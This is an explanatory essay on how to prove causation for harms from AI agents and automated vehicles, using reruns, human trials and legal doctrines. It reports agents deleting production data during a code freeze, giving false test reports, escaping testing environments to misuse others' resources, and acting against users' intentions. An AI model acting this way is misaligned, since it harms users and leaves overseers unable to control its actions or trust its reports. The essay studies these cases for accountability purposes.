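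The preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, give the approach speed of 17 mph but no speed at impact (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). A copy of the crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists 6 mph, but Waymo filed that report. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

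The figure is at least plausible. A driver who brakes as NIEON does needs about 0.3 seconds to slow from 17 to 14 mph, so the modeled human would have only just started braking at impact. If the car and the human brake equally hard, the human only has to start about a quarter of a second later to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6, and a computer could easily react that much faster.

The model's assumption about the approach matters more. If Waymo used NIEON in the usual way, the attentive human driver it models also drove past the school at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON does not model caution around things that block the view, such as a line of cars that might hide a child. The modeled driver can therefore be less careful than a good human driver, even though it reacts better than most.

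### What investigators have found

On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation that is mainly about whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the investigation, notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

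The NTSB's account, released on 3 March, is more detailed. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked, but by this account it was waiting in a queue. A queue outside a school at drop-off time is a fairly clear sign that children may be getting out.

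The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. The published figures make this possible but do not establish it, because the car could have left the 15 mph zone at the limit and accelerated gently to 17 mph before braking, even allowing for the distance it needed to brake.

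As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of at least the 30 seconds before contact, for the paths the software planned and predicted, and for every simulation related to the incident. With that material, someone outside the company could repeat the comparison from an earlier moment.

### Why the starting point can reverse the result

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off time and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. This counterfactual begins before the girl appears, so the car's speed at that moment can differ from its actual speed.

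A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose the attentive human responds after one second (an invented figure) and then brakes as NIEON does. At 17 mph, the car covers 7.6 meters before braking begins. Slowing to 14 mph, the speed at which it hits the girl, takes another 2.1 meters, so the car was 9.7 meters away when she appeared. The table keeps that distance and changes only the approach speed.

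| Approach speed | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 7.6 m | 2.1 m | 4.5 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 3.0 m | 3.6 m | Hits her at about 7 mph |
| 12 mph | 5.4 m | 4.4 m | 2.4 m | Stops in time |

With a half-second response time, the impact speed in the second row rises to about 9 mph, but the driver at 12 mph still stops. A car that had slowed earlier would also have been farther away when the girl appeared, which would have helped more.

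Waymo's car did better than an attentive human who approached at the same speed, and worse than one who approached at 12 mph. Both results can be correct because they are relevant to different claims. Waymo's comparison is a good response to a claim that the car reacted too late, but it can't rebut a claim that the car was driving too fast past a queue of cars outside a school, because the careful human in the comparison is driving at the same speed.

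An earlier start can also be unfair to the defendant. Taking another route would prevent almost any collision, and it is easy to recommend 12 mph after a child has run out. Someone would have to show that careful drivers slow down that much there. Investigators could measure how fast human drivers pass the same queue on ordinary school mornings, perhaps using the school's surveillance camera, which recorded the crash, and then repeat the calculation with the careful drivers' speeds.

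A newer model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, might help. Waymo (2026) introduced it in June 2026, and Schumann, Engström and colleagues describe it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026). ReD continually updates its estimate of what other road users will do and can respond by braking, swerving or both. Unlike NIEON, it can slow down before a conflict begins. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine it. Starting ReD as the car turned the corner would be a fairer test of caution, though investigators would still have to check that it slows near schools as careful people do.

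### Swapping in another model

For software agents, the closest equivalent to replacing the driver is to restore a run to just before the harmful step and let another model continue. As with other reruns, investigators need a working copy of the environment, many repetitions and placebo reruns for comparison. Shah's replay tool can swap models, but Shah reports no results from such swaps.

Most of the evidence comes from giving different models the same task from the beginning. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, the effect of changing the model depended on the type of mistake. When the original agent had acted on the wrong file, database or recipient, each of the five models caused harm in 17 to 21 percent of runs. When it had broken an explicit rule, the two OpenAI models never caused harm, while the other three did so in 23 to 30 percent of runs. Changing the model would therefore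 be more likely to change the result when an agent broke a rule such as a freeze than when it acted on the wrong database, although only eight rebuilds involved broken rules.

The starting point matters here, as it did in Santa Monica. A model that takes over at the harmful step inherits the conversation, the files and any earlier mistakes. In the Replit case, it would inherit the false test reports and read them as its own earlier work. That can be a handicap. In the experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models corrected a wrong claim much less often when it appeared in their own thoughts.

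Investigators should therefore substitute a competent model for the original agent at two points: just before the harmful step and at the start of the task. Suppose, using invented figures, that the competent model deletes the rows in 40 percent of runs when it takes over just before the deletion, but in only 5 percent when it does the whole task. A competent model might well have made the same last choice as the original agent, but the agent's earlier conduct had created the danger. Testing only the last step would miss this and partly excuse the agent.

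### Giving people the same task

If the comparator is a competent human, the most direct test is to recruit competent people and give them the same task. For the Replit rebuild, investigators could give experienced developers the broken search function, the same files and permissions as the agent had, the code freeze and a realistic deadline. They would not mention the incident, and would mix the task with others in which nothing can go wrong. A program would then check whether the production records still existed, as it does when agents are tested.

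No one appears to have published such a trial on a rebuilt agent incident. NIEON draws on recordings of how drivers respond in real crashes and near-crashes, and there seems to be no public equivalent for software. So even an obvious-sounding claim, such as that a competent developer would have checked the database, is still an expert's opinion.

Even a small trial could be useful. If 12 of 15 developers leave the records intact, the estimate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 93 percent. This would support the claim that a competent developer would probably have avoided the loss. If only 10 do, the interval is about 42 to 85 percent, which would not settle the question.

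Even a clear majority might not be enough for a claimant, because under the *Bolam* test a defendant could point to the three developers who ran the tests without checking. The court would have to decide whether those three followed a defensible practice or were careless. Interviews after the trial would help distinguish developers who always run the tests first from those who missed the relevant line.

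People in a trial also know that someone is watching, so they may take more care than they would at work, or they may take less because they have no real customer to lose. It is also hard to give them the history behind the original decision, since a developer who skims the transcript for 20 minutes does not know the project as well as one who has worked on it for a week.

### Adding the missing safeguard

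The third test keeps the original model and adds the protection that the developer or deployer allegedly left out, such as separate databases in the Replit case. It is the easiest to do well because the change is specific and often does not require predicting anyone's judgment.

Wang and colleagues ran 62 of their reconstructed incidents with safeguards taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes, such as separate production credentials. None of the five models caused harm when the safeguard was user confirmation or a system that tracks where data goes. Checks for particular text in an action were less effective, because attacks with different wording still caused some of the harm.

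The result for confirmation probably overstates how well it would work in practice, because the user in those experiments was a program that approved only actions the task had asked for. Real users may approve every request, including one to run the project's tests. To test whether confirmation would have prevented a particular loss, investigators would have to show people the message the agent would have displayed, with no extra information about the danger, and count how many refuse.

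### Could a person have caused the same outage?

Amazon has publicly compared its coding agent Kiro with a human. When reports linked Kiro to an outage in December 2025, the company replied that manual work could have caused the same fault.

The reply may well be true, but "could" means only that a person with the same access was able to make the same damaging change. Wang and colleagues' reckless scripts show no more than that for each rebuild. To show that replacing Kiro with a competent engineer would have made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that the engineer probably *would* have made the change.

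Suppose that, in a rebuild of the outage, Kiro makes the change in 40 percent of runs and experienced engineers make it in 2 percent. If the engineers make it in 45 percent instead, the agent did no worse than people would have done. Amazon's statement is true in both cases, so it cannot tell us which one we are in. (The figures are again invented.)

Two kinds of evidence could test whether an engineer would have avoided the outage. One is a trial in which engineers receive the same task, information and permissions as the agent. The other is the company's record of manual changes to comparable systems, which might show how often engineers with that access choose the same action and how often they cause an outage. The records would have the advantage of showing people at work rather than in an experiment, but they would need to cover similar tasks, since engineers may rarely cause outages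 only because they rarely attempt the risky work.

Investigators should also ask what rules applied to manual work. If an engineer needed a colleague's approval for such a change and the agent did not, a fair comparison would include that approval, which might have made the outage much less likely.

Even if Amazon proved that a person could have made the same mistake, the agent's action would still be a but-for cause of the outage, as long as the service would have kept running without it. The proof would mainly shift attention to the access that let one action do so much damage, whoever took it. The right way to test whether that access was a cause is to ask what the same agent would have done with narrower permissions. That a person could have made the same mistake is a reason to have restricted access.

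## Who must prove causation when the developer holds the evidence?

Amazon has the records that might show whether an engineer would also have caused the Kiro outage, but a customer who lost money in it does not. Developers and deployers usually control the agent's logs, its model and any system that could replay the run. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant must still prove the breach, the loss and the causal link between them. If the evidence on any of these is missing or evenly balanced, the claimant loses.

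The loss is usually easy to prove. Lemkin, for example, could see that his rows were gone. Proving that proper documentation would have changed the agent's choice is much harder. In the earlier example this took 220 reruns, and Replit and its model supplier would hold nearly everything needed to run them. If Lemkin's expert used a public model instead, Replit could object that the expert had tested a different agent.

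Reversing the burden of proof entirely would make developers pay for losses they did not cause whenever nobody could reconstruct the run. Claimants sometimes hold important evidence too, such as the settings on their own machines. Courts have mostly preferred narrower ways of helping claimants.

### Disclosure orders

In American federal courts, each side can demand material that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. The rules allow testing and sampling as well as copying, so a claimant could ask to rerun the original model from a restored state. Either side can also subpoena a model supplier that is not a party to the case. Developers will probably object that reruns are expensive and expose trade secrets. Judges can protect trade secrets with an order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

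*Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash, shows how this can work. The plaintiffs' software expert had studied the source code for Toyota's electronic throttle in a secure room. He testified that it contained defects that could make a car accelerate by itself, although NASA had found no evidence that the electronics were responsible for such incidents. The jury still had to infer that a defect had caused this crash, and it awarded $3 million.

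A disclosure order is useless if the provider has already deleted the log. In the United States, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter can remove any doubt that the duty has begun. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, directing the company to preserve all related materials (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). A private claimant can send a similar letter, but it must arrive before the provider deletes the logs.

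### Lost evidence

Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting.

The modern American rule on lost electronic records is more cautious. A federal judge can tell a jury to presume that a lost log was unfavorable only if the company destroyed it, or let it disappear, to keep it from the other side. If the company was careless, the judge can order only what is needed to offset the claimant's disadvantage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. A provider that deletes logs on a fixed schedule, before anyone has complained, will normally face neither consequence.

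English courts can also help claimants when a defendant should have created a record but never did. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a case about a ship worker's hearing loss, the employer had failed in its duty to measure noise levels. The Court of Appeal held that judges should then treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The same reasoning could apply to a company that broke a duty to log its agent's actions. It would be harder to apply where no such duty exists, which is probably true of most coding agents.

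A court can more easily use an adverse inference to fill in a missing fact than to settle a counterfactual. If Replit had deliberately deleted a row count, a court could presume that the rows were still there when `db:push` ran. But that presumption would not establish how the agent would have behaved with better documentation, because the row count would not have shown that either.

### Inferring negligence from the accident

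In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a passerby. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the shopkeeper had to explain. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It applies when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

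Cases involving agents often fail the first requirement because, as Herbosch points out, even a well-designed agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes. A deletion is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained the model carelessly. The inference is stronger if the complaint is about the agent's access. A routine test run should not be able to destroy a customer's live records, and if it does, someone probably set up the system badly.

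Control is also hard to establish when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) offers a possible answer. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. California's highest court required all of them to explain what had happened. The same court went further in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third and a pellet from one gun hit his eye. Each hunter had to prove that the pellet was not his. If two companies' agents both carelessly sent a command to delete a table, and the logs do not show which arrived first, a court could make each company prove that its agent was not responsible.

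### Compensation for a lost chance

Suppose that a missing safeguard would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing a loss of $100,000. Under the usual rule, the claimant receives nothing, because the safeguard would probably have made no difference. A proportional award would be

0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000

The two rules make different mistakes. In 100 such cases, the missing safeguard caused about 40 of the losses, though nobody knows which:

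| | All or nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Each claimant receives | $0 | $40,000 |
| Defendants pay in total | $0 | $4 million |
| Loss that the breaches caused | $4 million | $4 million |
| Underpayment to the 40 whose loss the breach caused | $4 million | $2.4 million |
| Overpayment to the 60 who would have lost anyway | $0 | $2.4 million |

The proportional rule makes defendants pay, in total, for exactly the harm they caused, which gives them a better reason to take precautions. But every claimant receives the wrong amount, and the errors total $4.8 million, compared with $4 million under the usual rule. The case for the proportional rule is strongest when the same defendant causes many similar losses, as the developer of a widely used agent might.

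English courts have refused to award damages in proportion to a lost chance in physical injury cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment lowered his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords ruled against the patient by three votes to two. For financial losses, however, the courts award a percentage of the loss when the outcome depends on what a third party would have decided. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company's lawyers had failed to warn it about a gap in a contract, and the company needed to show only a substantial chance that the seller would have agreed to better terms.

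It is unclear whether an agent's choice would count as a third party's decision under this rule. The agent is not a person, but its choice is uncertain in much the same way as a seller's. If courts accepted the comparison, a rerun frequency would be useful evidence of how large the chance was. However, reruns often give only a range for the probability of necessity. If the range is 40 to 100 percent, an award of 40 percent is the minimum the evidence supports rather than a neutral estimate.

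### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than these case-by-case remedies. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial later change, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new one.

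Software counts as a product, including an AI system that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. Courts can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, which could matter a great deal when a log runs to millions of tokens.

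Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 |
| A defect | The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances |
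| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely |

Suppose a personal agent is tidying a family's files and their photo archive disappears. The family asks for the agent's log, but the developer withholds it despite a court order. The court therefore presumes that the agent was defective. It could also presume that the defect caused the loss, not because of the refusal alone, but because lost files are typical of an agent that deletes things without checking.

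Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The developer could produce a storage log showing that a family member had deleted the photos the day before. It could also show through reruns that the agent deletes such an archive just as often with the alleged defect fixed. But to do this convincingly, the developer would have to disclose much of what it had refused to hand over.

The last presumption in the table fits AI agents best. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complexity and says claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case harder to prove. It doesn't define "likely", but the word presumably means something less than the ordinary standard of proof, since the presumption would otherwise add nothing. The presumption may therefore help most in countries where judges normally want something close to 90 percent certainty.

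However, the directive excludes many agent incidents. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover data that people use for professional purposes, so it would probably not cover Lemkin's executive records even if the deletion had happened in Europe in 2027. It also does not cover purely financial losses, which would probably exclude a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account.

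### The AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and in February 2025 announced plans to withdraw it. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims, including those brought by companies and those for any kind of loss that national law recognizes.

Its most important provision was a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. To rely on it, the claimant would have had to establish that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. The defendant would then have had to prove that the breach did not cause the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the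 link between breach and output excessively difficult to prove.

In the invented Replit calculation, Lemkin lost because the two links together had a probability of 47 percent. If the presumption had applied, the court would have accepted the first link and required him to prove only the second, which had a probability of 72 percent, so he would have won. The proposal also included disclosure orders for high-risk systems, and a court could presume a breach of duty if the defendant ignored one. Without the directive, national rules on proof govern both matters.

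### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, so it does not have to prove causation first. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspecting a causal link is enough, and two days for critical infrastructure incidents. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows with a complete one. The article does not prescribe a test of causation or require a comparison with what would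 have happened without the system.

It does protect the evidence, however. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that immediately replaced the faulty model and discarded the old one could break this rule.

Sardianos and colleagues object that such duties assume an operator who controls its own logs. When agents from several organizations work together, each provider may have too little of the record to judge the causal link. The duty also has little practical effect while the rules on high-risk systems are postponed. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to document and report serious incidents.

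### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with them, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

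California's AB 316 still allows OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The state uses the alleged warning signs to counter that argument. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would be stronger evidence of foreseeability if it showed how many of these incidents happened before July.

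The state has chosen claims that require relatively little proof of causation. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public prosecutor can obtain an injunction and penalties under this law without proving that the practice harmed anyone, so the state need only show that the alleged false statements about safety were likely to deceive the public. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It is also asking for restitution and the surrender of profits, for which it would have to connect the money to the unlawful practices.

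The other claim, public nuisance, does require causation. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court asked whether each company's conduct was a substantial factor in creating the hazard, and did not require the state to trace particular paint to particular houses. By the same reasoning, the state would have to show that weak isolation and monitoring were a substantial factor in the danger to the public, but not which of about 700 agents did the damage or what each would have done under different training. That question concerns the environment more than the agents' choices, so a replay with a properly sealed sandbox could be good evidence.

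OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Saying that every major lab has identified the problem may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it makes the danger harder to describe as unforeseeable.

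The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It makes all its factual allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. A private claimant without the state's subpoena powers would probably start with even less evidence.

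Four nonprofit groups have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other alleged incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Before the court will consider an injunction, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that the unfair practice caused them to lose money or property.

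### Admitting replay evidence

A replay is useful in court only if the judge lets the jury hear about it. In federal courts, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method that the expert applied reliably. Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether experts have reviewed and accepted it, whether standards control its use, and how often it is wrong.

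Replay does well on the first of these, because researchers can plant a known cause in a run and check whether the method finds it. Its error rate is harder to state, because errors can come from the restored state, the rebuild or chance. Wang and colleagues' old and new rebuilds of 11 incidents agreed on only 6, which is probably the most awkward figure for an expert relying on a rebuild.

Searching for a cause also raises the error rate. Suppose an expert calls something a cause if the lower end of its 95 percent interval is above zero. A factor with no effect then passes about 2.5 percent of the time. If the expert tests 20 such factors independently, the chance that at least one passes is

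1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

An expert could report only the successful test, so the other side needs a list of every test, including those that found nothing. *Daubert* applies only in the United States, and Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU leaves the admission of evidence to national rules.

The other side must also be able to repeat the work. Otherwise, a developer could choose the starting state, model settings and number of reruns in private and present only the result. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's expert access, under a protective order, to the source code of the DNA software they relied on. The right to challenge evidence is stronger in criminal cases, but the ruling shows that courts can order access to proprietary software without making it public.

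For an AI agent, both experts would need access to the original model, running from the same restored state, as well as the source code. The developer could keep the model on its own servers and accept experiments from both sides, with the interventions and number of reruns fixed in advance. A judge who does not trust either side to run the experiments can appoint a neutral expert.

### Independent investigators

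Alternatively, someone outside the dispute could investigate first. METR proposed such investigations on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Under the proposal, companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones.

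Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. They would need to run the models, analyze training data, read complete transcripts, and interview staff. The most thorough investigation would also include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. Ablation tests come closest to a but-for test of the developer's training choices, but few private claimants could carry them out themselves.

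Companies have legitimate concerns about confidentiality, because models and training data are among their most valuable secrets and outside researchers can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The usual compromise is to let the company check a report before publication, but this weakens the report's independence. Anthropic, for example, could veto or redact a review of its August 2026 risk report. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check, but Anthropic could have blocked that statement as well.

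Access can improve without legislation. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees for safety reviews. This makes it harder to argue that deep access is impossible, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

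Cost is a more serious objection for ordinary incidents. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Nobody will spend that long investigating a single lost database, and retraining a large model without part of its data could cost far more than most claims are worth. It makes more sense to reserve full investigations for severe incidents and failures that affect many people. One investigation could then establish how often a particular defect leads to harm, and each claimant would only have to show that their case fits the pattern.

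When investigations are voluntary, the company also decides whether to have one. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

The National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious model for investigating AI incidents, but American law bars the use of its accident reports, including its findings on probable cause, in lawsuits for damages. Courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. This separation encourages companies and witnesses to cooperate. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, claimants could use the recovered logs and measured facts, but they would still have to prove causation themselves.
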